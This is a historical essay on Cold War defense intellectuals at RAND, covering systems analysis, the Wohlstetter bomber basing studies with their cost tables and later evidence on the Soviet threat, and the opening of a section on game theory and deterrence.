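# Cold War defense intellectuals and the limits of analytical strategic advice

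## Who the defense intellectuals were and how they worked

The defense intellectuals were civilian scholars and analysts who advised the United States government on war and strategy during the Cold War. Most were economists, mathematicians, physicists or political scientists, and many worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, funded mainly by the Air Force. They studied where the country should base its bombers, what threats it should make and which weapons it should buy. In the 1960s some of them took government posts and were involved in the Vietnam War.

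Nuclear weapons gave the defense intellectuals their opportunity. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and within a few years both countries had far more powerful hydrogen bombs. No general had ever fought a war in which both sides had such weapons, so military experience counted for less than usual. In *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, a RAND guide for people who commission and use analysis, Quade and Boucher (1968) argued that experience of earlier wars might no longer be an adequate guide, and that nobody could discover how many missiles it would take to destroy a set of targets without calculation. The lack of precedent was a good reason to calculate, but a weaker reason to believe the answers, because it also left the analysts with nothing to check their results against.

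### RAND and the Air Force

Civilian scientists had gained some credibility with the airmen before the war ended. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* describes how scientists working for the Army Air Forces proposed stripping the armor from the B-29 bombers that flew against Japan. The lighter planes flew faster and more of them returned, although doctrine held that unprotected planes would be easy to shoot down.

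General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep civilian scientists advising the military after the war. In September 1945 Franklin Collbohm, an executive at the Douglas Aircraft Company, brought him a plan for a permanent body of such scientists, and Arnold helped find $10 million in unspent war funds to start it. Project RAND (short for "research and development") began that December under a contract with Douglas, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history by the professional society for operations research. The arrangement was awkward because Douglas made aircraft and RAND would advise the Air Force on them. In February 1948 the Air Force chief of staff approved a separation, and RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation on May 14. The Ford Foundation helped with an interest-free loan of $1 million and a guarantee on a bank loan, according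 to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*.

RAND worked for the Air Force on generous terms. *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a RAND anniversary volume, lists a broad mandate, access to the service's decision-makers, protection from its doctrine, and as much freedom as possible for RAND to pick its own subjects. The mathematician John Williams persuaded General Curtis LeMay, who supervised the project, that RAND needed social scientists as well as engineers, and within two years it had gathered about 200 academics. RAND also paid the mathematician John von Neumann $200 a month for any thoughts on war he had while shaving.

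Still, by Prasad and Schneider's figures, the Air Force provided 95 percent of RAND's outside funding at the start and 68 percent in 1959. When the Air Force commissioned a study to show that the Navy's Polaris missile was inferior to its own bombers, RAND's analysts concluded that Polaris was superior. They also challenged the B-70, a bomber the Air Force wanted. In 1959 the Air Force froze RAND's budget, perhaps partly because of these disagreements, although the Air Force's own budget was also shrinking.

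Much of the work was secret because it drew on war plans and intelligence. Even RAND's 1959 lectures on method had to be declassified before they appeared in print. Outsiders could rarely check a study, so the checking fell to the client and to colleagues, who attacked drafts in sessions known as "murder boards". The client also made the decisions. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch (1955) explained that when no option is best in every circumstance, the analyst works out what it would cost to insure against the bad cases, and the Air Force makes the "command decision". When people had different aims, the analyst could only report that system X suited one and system Y another.

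### The people

The best-known defense intellectuals differed in their training and in their ideas about nuclear strategy. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist and historian of naval technology, argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led the RAND study of bomber bases that established the institute's reputation. Herman Kahn, a physicist, wrote at length and in public about how a nuclear war might go and how a country might survive one. William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), promoted counterforce, the strategy of aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's forces rather than its cities. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who spent only about a year at RAND, treated war and the threat of war as a kind of bargaining.

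Economists brought RAND's methods into government. Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics division, became comptroller of the Defense Department in 1961 and introduced program budgeting, which sorts spending by military purpose. Alain Enthoven, a younger RAND economist, headed the department's systems analysis office. They worked for Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, who used analysis more than he produced it, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* credits his rise to his "masterful use of arithmetic" as a wartime officer.

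Walt Rostow was an economic historian at MIT with a theory of how poor countries grow rich, and he later became President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who studied decisions under uncertainty, worked on the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War and gave it to the newspapers in 1971.

The defense intellectuals disagreed about many things, including whether a nuclear war could stay limited and whether bombing North Vietnam would work. So the outcome in Vietnam does not by itself discredit the bomber studies, nor do those studies show that Rostow's advice was sound.

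### From operations research to systems analysis

Operations research applies data and mathematics to make better use of existing forces and equipment. Hitch's standard example is the choice of a formation for American bombers flying deep into Germany. The planes, bombs, targets and German defenses were fixed, and there was a clear goal, to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. With a little simplification, there were at most sixteen cases to compare.

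Systems analysis compares whole alternative forces or policies by cost and effectiveness, to decide what to buy or do. When the planes being compared do not exist yet, their speed, range and altitude become variables, and so do the bases, the bombs, the targets and whatever the enemy will have built by then. Hitch counted about ten variables in a crude version. If each can take two values, there are 2<sup>10</sup> combinations, or 1,024; with four values each, there are 4<sup>10</sup>, more than a million. Faster computers help with the arithmetic, but somebody has to supply data for every case, so the analyst drops most of the variables. Hitch thought that most systems analyses that fail do so at this point, because the analyst has left out something critical or buried it among unimportant details.

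An operations researcher usually has a client who already knows what "more efficient" means. According to Quade and Boucher, the systems analyst's difficulty is often in deciding what ought to be done at all. Around 1950, when RAND's analysts began to take on national strategy, experienced military analysts in the Pentagon objected that strategy was an art and would remain one. Quade and Boucher judged them "only partially right", conceding that the objection had some merit.

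One of Hitch's examples best shows what the wider view could achieve. Air Defense Command estimated that its interceptors, as armed, had a fifty percent chance of killing a bomber they met. That was far better than anything in the Second World War, and most experienced officers were content. RAND's analysts added up what it cost to buy and run an interceptor and bring it within range of a bomber, and the sum was so large that saving on rockets made no sense. Heavier armament would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half and reduce performance by about five percent. Hitch admitted that some officers had probably worked this out without written calculations, but the doctrine changed only after the study.

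### The steps, and the problem of the criterion

Quade and Boucher divide every such study into five elements, which they illustrate with a family buying a washing machine. The objective is clean clothes. The alternatives are the machines on sale, though a more thoughtful analyst might add the laundromat. The costs are the price plus five years of water, electricity and repairs. The model is whatever turns these facts into predictions, in this case some rough arithmetic. The criterion is the measure used to rank the alternatives.

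In an invented example, a small washing machine costs $400 over five years and holds 10 pounds of laundry, while a large one costs $600 and holds 18. If the criterion is capacity per dollar, the large machine is better, with 3 pounds per $100 against 2.5. If the criterion is the lowest cost for handling the family's usual 10-pound wash, the small one is better and saves $200. The machines and prices are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the criterion.

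L. D. Attaway makes the same point about aircraft engines in a chapter of Quade and Boucher's book. A modest new engine gives the best ratio of performance to research money, but it is the wrong choice if the Air Force needs more performance than that engine can reach. He therefore advised against using such ratios unless the decision-maker doesn't care about absolute levels of cost and effect. The popular demand for maximum effectiveness at minimum cost is worse because it can't be met, since the minimum cost is zero, which buys nothing. L. Mendel Rivers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, joked that on cost-effectiveness grounds the army should go back to bows and arrows. That is a fair criticism of analysts who look only at price, but not of those who first specify what the weapon has to do.

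In military problems, the right measure is seldom obvious. Attaway listed several possible measures for an interceptor force: the chance of a kill per attempt, kills per flight, bombers shot down in a whole campaign, and Americans left alive at the end. One deployment of interceptors can shoot down more bombers than another and still allow more damage to the country. The number of Americans left alive is closest to what people care about, but it is by far the hardest to calculate, so analysts are constantly tempted to use something easier to count.

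Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually chose as their criterion the first plausible measure that came to mind. Two years later he reported that RAND had struggled with criteria for eight years with "at best, moderate success", and had learned mostly which ones to avoid. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, argued that objectives need to be clarified and defined, and that it was a false hope to expect an authority to supply them. This gives the analyst considerable influence over objectives, which the client is supposed to decide.

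### Four ways for advice to go wrong

Analytical advice can fail because the model is faulty, because the inputs are bad, because the analyst answers a badly chosen question, or because the client ignores sound advice or uses it to justify a decision he has already made. People who argue about AI advisers cite the defense intellectuals as an earlier case of very clever advisers using the best computers of their day to help a government make decisions about war. Whether a much cleverer machine would do better depends largely on which of these failures caused the harm, since more intelligence may fix a faulty model but do little to make a president accept advice he does not want.

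An internally correct model can still mislead when its results are cited without its limits. Melvin Dresher, a RAND mathematician, analyzed an air war as a game in which each side divides its planes between attacking enemy airfields, defending its own and supporting its troops. In his solution, the campaign always ends with both sides sending every plane to support the troops. That follows almost directly from the assumption that both sides know from the start how many strikes the campaign will last, because near a known end a surviving air force would have no later use. Real commanders do not know when a campaign will end, and Dresher listed this assumption among the limits of his model, along with the assumption that every plane does every job equally well.

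Bad inputs are harder to fix, because some of the numbers do not exist. Hitch imagined an analyst who makes a best guess on each of ten uncertain matters and has a sixty percent chance of being right on each. The chance of being right on all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 percent, so the plan rests on a future that almost certainly won't happen. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became Secretary of Defense, gave another example in Quade and Boucher's volume. Suppose that the Soviet Union has 800 missiles and that the Americans cannot at first locate 200 of them. After an American first strike, 350 are left. If the two sides then attack each other's cities and the war ends, the money should have gone to shelters and defenses. If both sides spare cities for several months, the Americans can reduce the missiles to 55, and more of the money should have gone to offensive forces.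 The best way to spend the money depends on how long the restraint lasts. Nobody could know that, and many studies tacitly assumed that the war would end almost at once.

RAND's first big systems analysis started from a badly chosen question. It examined some 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers to find the best plan for bombing the Soviet Union, but it was of little use to war planners. In Prasad and Schneider's account, the analysts went astray by seeking the most damage at the least cost. More computing would not have helped. Hitch wrote, possibly with this study in mind, that it is easy to choose a criterion that guarantees the best system for the wrong war. He added that people make the same mistake without any analysis.

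Clients who overruled their advisers were not always being obstinate. Hitch's paper describes how the television network CBS used a UNIVAC computer to forecast the 1952 election from early returns. The forecast was right, but the human experts were so sure of the opposite that they suppressed it. At the 1954 election, the machine was "grotesquely wrong" and the experts did tolerably well. In RAND's anniversary volume, the analyst Carl Builder recalls that in the 1980s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, repeatedly rebuffed colleagues of his who thought that precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones against many targets. One of its former commanders later conceded that he had been wrong. But Builder worked at RAND, and celebratory volumes tend to include the predictions that came true.

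Using analysis to justify a conclusion already wanted is harder to detect than ignoring it, because from outside it looks like respect for the evidence. The Polaris commission was an attempt to do this, and it failed because the analysts would not supply the conclusion. Hitch knew that a clever systems analysis could hide a conflict over aims as well as a clever essay could. *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove* (Szalai, 2014), a dissertation on three lines of RAND research between 1948 and 1963, goes further and argues that the ideas lasted more because they came with a story that sounded scientific and rational than because they matched reality. Without a nuclear war to test the ideas, it is hard to prove or refute the claim that their match with reality mattered less. A story that sounds scientific and rational could also help a sound study last as easily as a bad one.

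## The bomber basing study, 1951 to 1956

In 1950 the mathematician Edwin Paxson and his team completed RAND's first large systems analysis, a bomber study with 400,000 configurations. Seeking the most damage for the money, they settled on a large fleet of cheap turboprop bombers. Many would carry no atomic bomb and would fly only to overwhelm the Soviet defenses with numbers.

The case for turboprops was reasonable. They burn less fuel than jets over long distances, and a defense facing too many bombers shoots down a smaller share of them. But most senior Air Force officers were pilots who wanted fast, high-flying jets, and they objected that the analysts had not properly valued the lives of the crews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same money buys either 500 slow bombers, which destroy 60 targets and lose 200 planes, or 200 fast ones, which destroy 50 targets and lose 40. The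 slow fleet does more damage per dollar, but a commander who has to send the crews might well choose the fast one. The Air Force rejected the recommendation and bought the jet-powered B-52.

Paxson's team had concentrated on what would happen to bombers in flight, but RAND's next big study focused on what might happen to them before takeoff.

### The question and the four distances

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked RAND about the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). Albert Wohlstetter took on the work with three colleagues. In the full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), they aimed to show how to think about bases in general and then to find the best ones for the bombers of 1956 to 1961. They took the planned aircraft as given and stressed that they were not choosing between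 types of bomber, which kept them out of the quarrel that had sunk Paxson's study.

The study started from the Air Force's program for 1956, which included about 1,600 B-47 medium jet bombers and RB-47s, the reconnaissance version, along with some 300 older heavy bombers. In peacetime most of them would sit on 30 bases in the United States. A B-47 could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling, but Soviet industry was between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from those bases. So when war began, nearly all the medium bombers would move to about 70 bases overseas and stay there for several days before flying their first mission. Roughly half of these were operating bases, where bombers would be kept between strikes.

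Wohlstetter and his colleagues studied how the cost and strength of the bomber force depended on the distances from its bases to their targets, to good entry points into Soviet defenses, to their source of supply, and to the airfields from which the enemy could attack them.

The cost of a bomber system rose with the distance to the target, at a rate that depended on how the bombers refueled. The basing study estimated that a B-47 system refueled in the air cost three times as much as an unrefueled one at a radius of 3,600 miles, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200, because the tankers also needed fuel to get there. Landing to refuel was far cheaper. Equipping and supplying a refueling base added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, not counting the cost of defending the base.

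The point where bombers entered Soviet airspace mattered because the shortest routes from America cross the Arctic, and the Soviet Union could mass its fighters in the north to intercept them. Most of those fighters could operate only by day. Bombers that landed to refuel around the edges of the Soviet Union could approach from several sides and use the southern routes, where they could fly in darkness with little or no detour.

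Keeping a wing overseas cost over 50 percent more than keeping it at home, but the length of the supply line barely changed the cost of an overseas wing. Climate could matter more, since building a base in the Arctic could cost five or more times as much as building one elsewhere.

Bases near the Soviet Union were close to the targets and the good entry points, but Soviet bombers could also reach them easily. A third of the planned overseas operating bases were within range of Soviet light bombers, and all were within range of medium bombers. Five-sixths of the overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was thin.

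The study compared four ways of resolving this conflict. The bombers could operate in wartime from advanced bases close to the Soviet Union, much as the Air Force had planned, though with better defenses. They could operate from intermediate overseas bases, farther from the Soviet Union. They could also be based in the United States and either refuel entirely in the air or land overseas only to refuel.

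### Counting the bombers that never take off

Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared bomber forces by their ability to strike after being attacked. In each campaign they calculated, the Soviet Union bombed the American bases first, the United States struck with what remained, and the two sides then continued to exchange strikes. The obvious comparison would have considered only how many planes the money bought and how many of them enemy fighters would shoot down.

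A hypothetical example shows how much a surprise attack can change the comparison. Suppose a planner with $400 million can buy either 100 bombers at $4 million each and keep them close to the enemy, or 80 bombers at $5 million each, with the extra equipment needed to reach their targets from safer bases. If nobody attacks the bases, the first option provides 25 percent more bombers. If a surprise attack destroys 70 of the cheaper bombers on the ground and 15 of the more expensive ones, the first option leaves 30 bombers and the second leaves 65, more than twice as many. The cost per surviving bomber is then $13.3 million for the first option and about $6.2 million for the second.

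The result depends on what the enemy can do, so the analyst has to estimate the enemy's attack as well as his own side's costs. If the expensive force still loses 15 of its 80 bombers, the two forces have the same number left when the cheap force loses 35 of its 100. A weaker attack that destroyed only 10 bombers in the cheap force and 2 in the expensive one would leave 90 against 78, and the planner should then have bought the cheap force.

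The study found that parked bombers were very easy to destroy. It assumed a 40-kiloton bomb, about twice the power of the one dropped on Nagasaki, with an aiming error of 4,000 feet, and estimated that it would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the planes exposed on most bases. Bases in the United States were also vulnerable. With 120 bombs and a surprise strike, the Soviet Union could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers. With adequate warning the figure fell below 20 percent, because the crews could fly the planes away. The study concluded that the best way to protect bombers was to have them away from their bases when the bombs arrived.

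Overseas bases had too little warning to evacuate their bombers before an attack, and moving the bases part of the way back to the United States did not help. Intermediate bases were still outside the American radar network, and although the enemy could attack them less often, one atomic attack would be enough to destroy a base.

A refueling base fit the principle much better. A wing of B-47s needed about two hours to refuel, and Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets would need at least four and a half hours to find planes that had landed in Britain, prepare an attack and reach them. The estimate for French Morocco was ten and a half hours. SAC could also use more bases than it needed, vary the pattern of visits and put dummy bombers on the empty bases.

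The Soviet Union might attack the refueling bases. The analysts worked through a case with 60 bases, half of them with two runways. A runway is still usable if 6,000 feet of it survives, so the bombs would have to be placed accurately. They calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 300 very large bombs to be 80 percent sure of closing 35 of the 60 bases. Even this would not have crippled SAC, which needed only about half of the bases in a simultaneous strike, and it would have left about 300 fewer bombs to use against the planes in America.

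### Costs, losses and the choice of criterion

The table gives the extra three-year cost, in billions of dollars, of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets with B-47s. The number in brackets is how many bombers each system had to hold in reserve to replace those destroyed on the ground. In the low case the Soviet Union commits 30 atomic bombs against SAC, and in the high case 240. The intermediate figures are for bases around the edges of the Soviet Union and do not cover the high case.

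| Base system | Low attack | Moderate attack | High attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, refueling on the ground overseas | 18.3 (40) | 22.3 (395) | 30.2 (913) |
| US bases, refueling in the air | 36.0 (22) | 41.8 (256) | 59.6 (977) |
| Advanced bases overseas | 28.4 (580) | 42.5 (1,500) | 59.8 (3,020) |
| Intermediate bases overseas | 32.0 (140) | 50.2 (980) | – |

Ground refueling is cheapest in every case because refueling in the air takes so many tankers. In the low case, the air-refueled force needs 1,090 large tankers and 873 smaller ones, while the ground-refueled force needs 44 large and 242 smaller. The ground-refueled force does not always lose the fewest bombers, and in the moderate case it loses more on the ground than the air-refueled force does.

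The overseas system does worse as the Soviet attack grows. In the high case, it has to buy 3,020 replacement bombers at roughly $9.8 million each, about half of its total cost. That case is harsher on the overseas system than on the others because the study assumes two Soviet strikes for every one by the overseas force, on the grounds that damaged bases would launch late.

The same figures show that the main conclusion did not depend on a strong Soviet attack. Without the 580 ground losses in the low case, the advanced overseas system would cost about $5.7 billion less, or $22.7 billion, which is still more than the $18.3 billion for ground refueling. The calculation is crude, since a planner who expected no attack would design both forces differently. But it suggests that ground refueling was a good choice against a weak Soviet Union too, and that the size of the Soviet attack mainly determined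 how bad the existing plan was.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues also reversed the criterion and asked how many targets each system could destroy for $40 billion in the face of a moderate attack. Ground refueling could destroy 501, the advanced overseas bases 165 and air refueling 88. The overseas and ground-refueled forces had almost the same number of bombers, 3,767 and 3,787. However, the overseas force could send only 1,000 at a time and held the rest to replace losses, while the ground-refueled force could send 3,137 and overwhelm the Soviet defenses. Ground refueling costs a little over half as much as its rivals under the first criterion and destroys three to six times as many targets under the second, so a briefer who wants to impress an audience will naturally prefer the second.

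The analysts also tested what would happen if Soviet forces proved stronger than planners expected. In that case, the $40 billion would destroy 265 targets if spent on a force using ground refueling, 67 with advanced overseas bases and 13 with air refueling. This is probably the best argument in the report, because it does not depend on any single estimate of the Soviet threat.

The analysts acknowledged that nearly all the campaigns they studied were against Soviet industry. They noted that overseas operating bases had an advantage against armies advancing into Europe, because SAC could adjust its strikes more quickly from them. Those bases would also look better against industry if the Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs proved much smaller than expected.

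RAND's *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952) had meanwhile estimated the cost of another remedy, which was to split a wing of 30 B-36 heavy bombers among three complete bases about 20 miles apart, so that one bomb could destroy no more than a third of it. A new wing arranged this way would cost about 20 percent more than one on a single base, mostly for runways, buildings and 37 percent more people. But an enemy could attack all three bases with three bombs. Wohlstetter's team compared how many bombers would survive different numbers of Soviet bombs. They found that dispersal worked well against a small stockpile but helped very little against a large one, whereas getting the bombers off the ground protected them against both.

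### What the Air Force accepted

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND in 1952 to hurry the work, and the team finished this phase in 1953. They briefed officers throughout the Air Staff and in several commands. The Air Staff also set up a committee, which completed its analysis of the study that September. Later that year the Air Force's leaders approved the main recommendations. They dropped the plan to move almost all the medium bombers to overseas operating bases and planned instead to use many of those bases for refueling.

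It is hard to tell how much of this change RAND caused. In its full report of April 1954, RAND called the old plan the "formerly programmed" system and noted that the Air Force already meant to fly some medium wings from home. It attributed the change to the growing Soviet stockpile. The Air Force had always planned to operate its heavy bombers in a similar way. It seems most likely that the study sped up and organized a change that some officers already favored.

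The recommendation was also easy to accept because no one had to give up an aircraft they favored. It called for about as many bombers as the Air Force already planned to buy, somewhat fewer tankers, and overseas sites that were mostly on the existing list.

Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC until 1957, never relied on the preferred system as fully as its designers wished. He wanted bombers that could reach the Soviet Union from the United States without landing. SAC bought a fleet of KC-135 jet tankers to refuel the B-52s in the air. RAND had found this method too expensive for the B-47, and for the B-52 it still came out 70 to 80 percent costlier than refueling on the ground. From 1957 SAC also kept some armed B-47s on overseas bases with rotating crews, which was close to the practice Wohlstetter had warned against. SAC relied on keeping part of the force ready to leave within minutes.

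LeMay had reasons to prefer refueling in the air. A bomber that never lands abroad does not need another government's permission to use its bases. Wohlstetter and his colleagues had judged a large-scale loss of allies "quite remote". Within ten years the United States had left its bases in Morocco at the Moroccan government's request. Their study had tested the loss of bases and still favored ground refueling, but a commander might reasonably pay extra to avoid depending on foreign governments.

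LeMay also disagreed with the study's premise that Soviet bombs would fall on his airfields first, because he intended to strike first himself. Robert Sprague, an industrialist who was advising the government on the defense of SAC in 1957, later recalled LeMay telling him that he did not expect to be caught on the ground. American reconnaissance planes would see the Soviet bombers assembling, and LeMay would destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was what he would do.

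### Missiles and the second study

The first study relied on warning of an attack, which missiles would take away. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) examined how intercontinental missiles would affect SAC if the Soviet Union had them by the end of the decade. They thought better radar might give two and a half to three minutes of warning, which "would barely permit even prayer". On their assumptions, about 150 missiles could destroy over 80 percent of the bombers.

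Their remedy was concrete. Early missiles would be inaccurate, so the defender could shrink the area within which each one was dangerous. If *R* is the distance within which a bomb destroys its target, and *C* is the radius of the circle around the aiming point in which half the bombs land, the chance that one bomb destroys a small target is

1 − (1/2)<sup>(*R*/*C*)²</sup>

Wohlstetter and Hoffman assumed a 500-kiloton bomb and an aiming error, *C*, of 3 nautical miles, meaning that half the bombs would land within that distance of the target. A bomb landing within 17,400 feet, or about 2.9 nautical miles, would destroy an unprotected bomber, so the chance of destroying it was nearly one in two. An underground shelter built to withstand 55 pounds per square inch of blast pressure reduced that distance to 3,600 feet and the chance to about 2.7 percent. A much stronger shelter, which nobody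 yet knew how to build, would reduce the distance to 600 feet and the chance to less than 0.1 percent.

The chance of success falls so steeply because the formula squares the ratio of the bomb's danger distance to the aiming error, so the chance also rises quickly when the attacker's aim improves. In the study's example, a skilled bomber crew could drop a 25-megaton bomb with an error of 1,500 feet. The bomb would have a danger distance of 1,800 feet against even the toughest shelters, which gives a 63 percent chance of success. Even if shelters protected bomber crews against missiles, the crews would still need warning to escape an attack by other bombers.

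The team considered the two threats together in RAND's R-290, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). The report argued that deterrence depends on the force that could strike back after an attack, so the number of bombers before a war is a poor measure of it. A large but unprotected force might even make war more likely, because the enemy could win by striking first but not otherwise. Wohlstetter made this argument public in a 1958 essay.

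Much of the study consists of hypothetical attacks. A team that included engineers, meteorologists and Air Force officers with bomber experience planned them in detail on maps. In one attack, set in 1956, 148 Soviet bombers avoid the radar network where they can and destroy 95 percent of the American aircraft. In another, 56 bombers fly in almost singly and damage or destroy 86 percent of SAC's bombers. The analysts complained that official war games were too reassuring because the Soviet side flew into the American defenses and gave plenty of warning, when a sensible enemy would go around them.

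RAND recommended some fifty measures in four groups, at a total cost of $3.4 billion over six years:

- Forcing the enemy to send a bigger raid, which is easier to detect, cost $1.73 billion. Nearly all of this was for aircraft shelters, which were also the protection against missiles.
- Better warning cost $848 million, including radar along the southern approaches and the transfer of bomber units from the coasts to the interior.
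- A faster response by SAC cost $357 million.
- Recovery after an attack, with alternate airfields, fuel stores and better communications, cost $465 million.

The groups of measures depended on one another. For instance, more bases made an attack easier to detect, but detection was useless if crews took hours to get ready. One measure, a network of detectors that would report the first nuclear explosion at any SAC base to all the others, would initially cost about $3 million. The whole program would add about 5 percent to the planned spending on SAC and its defense. RAND estimated that with the program, the force could destroy 85 percent of a list of Soviet urban targets after a joint attack by missiles and bombers. If the same money were spent on more bombers, with none on alert, the force could destroy at most 8 percent.

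The analysts avoided saying how many bombers the country needed and argued only that it should protect whatever force it bought. They also answered the argument for striking first, arguing that an American government would need time and wide consultation to decide on war, which would put secrecy at risk. Even a country planning to strike first, they added, would need a protected force to avoid being attacked while it prepared.

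The government adopted much of the cheaper advice. By about 1960 it had a third of SAC's bombers on ground alert, a plan that predated the study, and it later built a network of bomb alarms. It did not build the aircraft shelters, which made up half the program's cost. The Air Force and Navy instead put missiles in hardened underground silos and in submarines, where the same reasoning about survival applied.

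### The Soviet threat in later evidence

Critics have asked whether the Soviet Union of the 1950s could have carried out the attacks described in the two basing studies, and the answer differs between them.

The first study holds up reasonably well. Its low case needed only 30 atomic bombs, and later unofficial estimates put the 1956 Soviet stockpile at a few hundred. The Soviet Union had built more than 800 Tu-4s, its main bomber and a copy of the American B-29. These could reach the overseas bases, so the Air Force had good reason not to keep most of its bombers there. An attack on the American mainland was much less plausible, because a Tu-4 could get there only on a one-way flight.

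The second study relied more on the Soviet ability to reach America, which it badly overestimated. For 1961 it assumed attacks by as many as 500 heavy bombers, the types NATO called Bears and Bisons, or by 250 intercontinental missiles. By later counts the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers then and only a handful of intercontinental missile launch pads. Even the 56-bomber raid it assumed for 1956 would have required almost every Bear and Bison in service to be in working order, with crews who had only just started to fly them.

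The error came mostly from outside RAND. The analysts relied on Air Force intelligence for Soviet strength and thought they were being cautious because they often assumed lower numbers than it estimated. They pointed out that earlier estimates had been too low, since the Soviet atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and Bear bomber had all arrived sooner than expected. But the Air Force's estimates of Soviet bombers were now much too high, and the Air Force was also asking Congress for money for its own bombers. In July 1956, two months before the study appeared, American U-2 spy planes began to photograph Soviet airfields and found far fewer heavy bombers than predicted, but very few people were allowed to know this.

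The analysts were closer to the truth about American forces than about Soviet ones. By Sprague's account, LeMay agreed in September 1957 to a surprise test of SAC's readiness, and not one bomber could have taken off within six hours. The bombers were as slow to respond as the analysts had said, but the Soviet Union had barely any force that could have exploited this.

Soviet intentions are harder to judge. Soviet military writers in the mid-1950s did discuss hitting first if an American attack seemed imminent. Documents and memoirs available since the Cold War have not revealed a plan to destroy SAC in an unprovoked surprise attack, but the General Staff's archives remain largely closed. The two sides also seem to have thought differently about one-way bomber flights. In R-290, most of the Soviet crews on these flights escape to Mexico or to waiting submarines. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet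 leader, recalled in his memoirs that he had thought it ridiculous when the designer of the Bison proposed landing in Mexico.

RAND's analysts argued that an attack would be less risky for the Soviet Union than people supposed. They did not claim that one was coming, which they said depended on Soviet intentions. When others objected that Soviet leaders were too cautious to gamble, the analysts replied that American planners had thought the same of Japan in November 1941, when the Japanese were debating whether the odds for Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 in favor or against. This is a fair argument for modest spending on protection, but a weaker one for the shelters, which would have cost $1.7 billion to meet a missile threat that did not reach the predicted numbers until years later. Officials were probably right not to build them, though they could not have known it at the time.

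### Argument or air of science

The basing study might seem to support Szalai's claim that a scientific-sounding story kept RAND's ideas alive. It had nearly 400 pages of tables and curves, secrecy kept most outsiders from reading it, and its figure of 501 targets destroyed was far more exact than anyone's knowledge of Soviet air defenses.

Paxson's study is good evidence that this explanation is incomplete. It had at least as much mathematics, came from the same institute, and went to the same client a few years earlier, but it failed. Wohlstetter also had an argument that an officer could follow without the tables. Parked bombers are fragile, bases near the enemy get little warning, and a plane that lands at such a base for two hours is harder to catch than one stationed there. The calculations showed that the conclusion held over a wide range of assumptions, which a critic could change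 to test it.

The Air Force's interests explain its response at least as much as the quality of RAND's argument does. The Air Force accepted the advice that fitted its existing bombers and bases, and rejected a cheap turboprop that its pilots did not want to fly. It adopted alerts and alarms but not the expensive shelters. LeMay was under the same institutional pressures and had heard the same arguments, and he used the parts that suited a force meant to strike first. RAND seems to have needed a good argument to succeed, but it had the most success with recommendations that required the smallest sacrifices from the Air Force.

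## Game theory and the theory of deterrence, 1950 to 1961

The basing studies estimated how many American bombers would survive a Soviet attack. They dealt much less with how a threat of retaliation affects an opponent, or how a government can make a threat believable when carrying it out would be disastrous. In the 1950s several defense intellectuals took up these questions, some of them using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

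### A game with two targets

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out game theory in a 1944 book, and RAND put a large effort into developing it. Dalkey recalled in *Games and Simulations* (1964), a RAND paper, that military analysts liked it because it was the first model that seemed suited to a conflict, where an opponent controls some of the variables. The theory worked best for zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses.

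Suppose an attacker can raid one of two targets, worth 3 and 1, and the defender can guard only one of them. A raid on a guarded target achieves nothing. The table shows what the attacker gains.

| | Defender guards the richer target | Defender guards the poorer target |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker raids the richer target | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker raids the poorer target | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who always raids the richer target gets nothing once the defender guesses his habit, so he has to vary his choice at random. Let *p* be the probability that he raids the richer target. If the defender guards that target, the attacker gains 1 − *p* on average, and if the defender guards the other one, he gains 3*p*. Raising *p* improves one figure and worsens the other, so the attacker guarantees himself the most by making them equal:

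1 − *p* = 3*p*, so *p* = 1/4

The raider should attack the richer target one time in four, which gains him 0.75 on average whatever the defender does. If the defender guards the richer target with probability *q*, he loses 3(1 − *q*) on average when the raider attacks it and *q* when the raider attacks the other. These losses are equal when *q* = 3/4, and his average loss is then also 0.75.

The attacker usually goes for the poorer target because the defender is usually guarding the richer one. If the attacker tossed a fair coin instead, a defender who always guarded the richer target would hold him to an average payoff of 0.5. Schelling (1959), in *Randomization of threats and promises*, explained that the purpose of randomizing is to stop the adversary from predicting one's decision. Either side could announce its odds in advance without losing anything.

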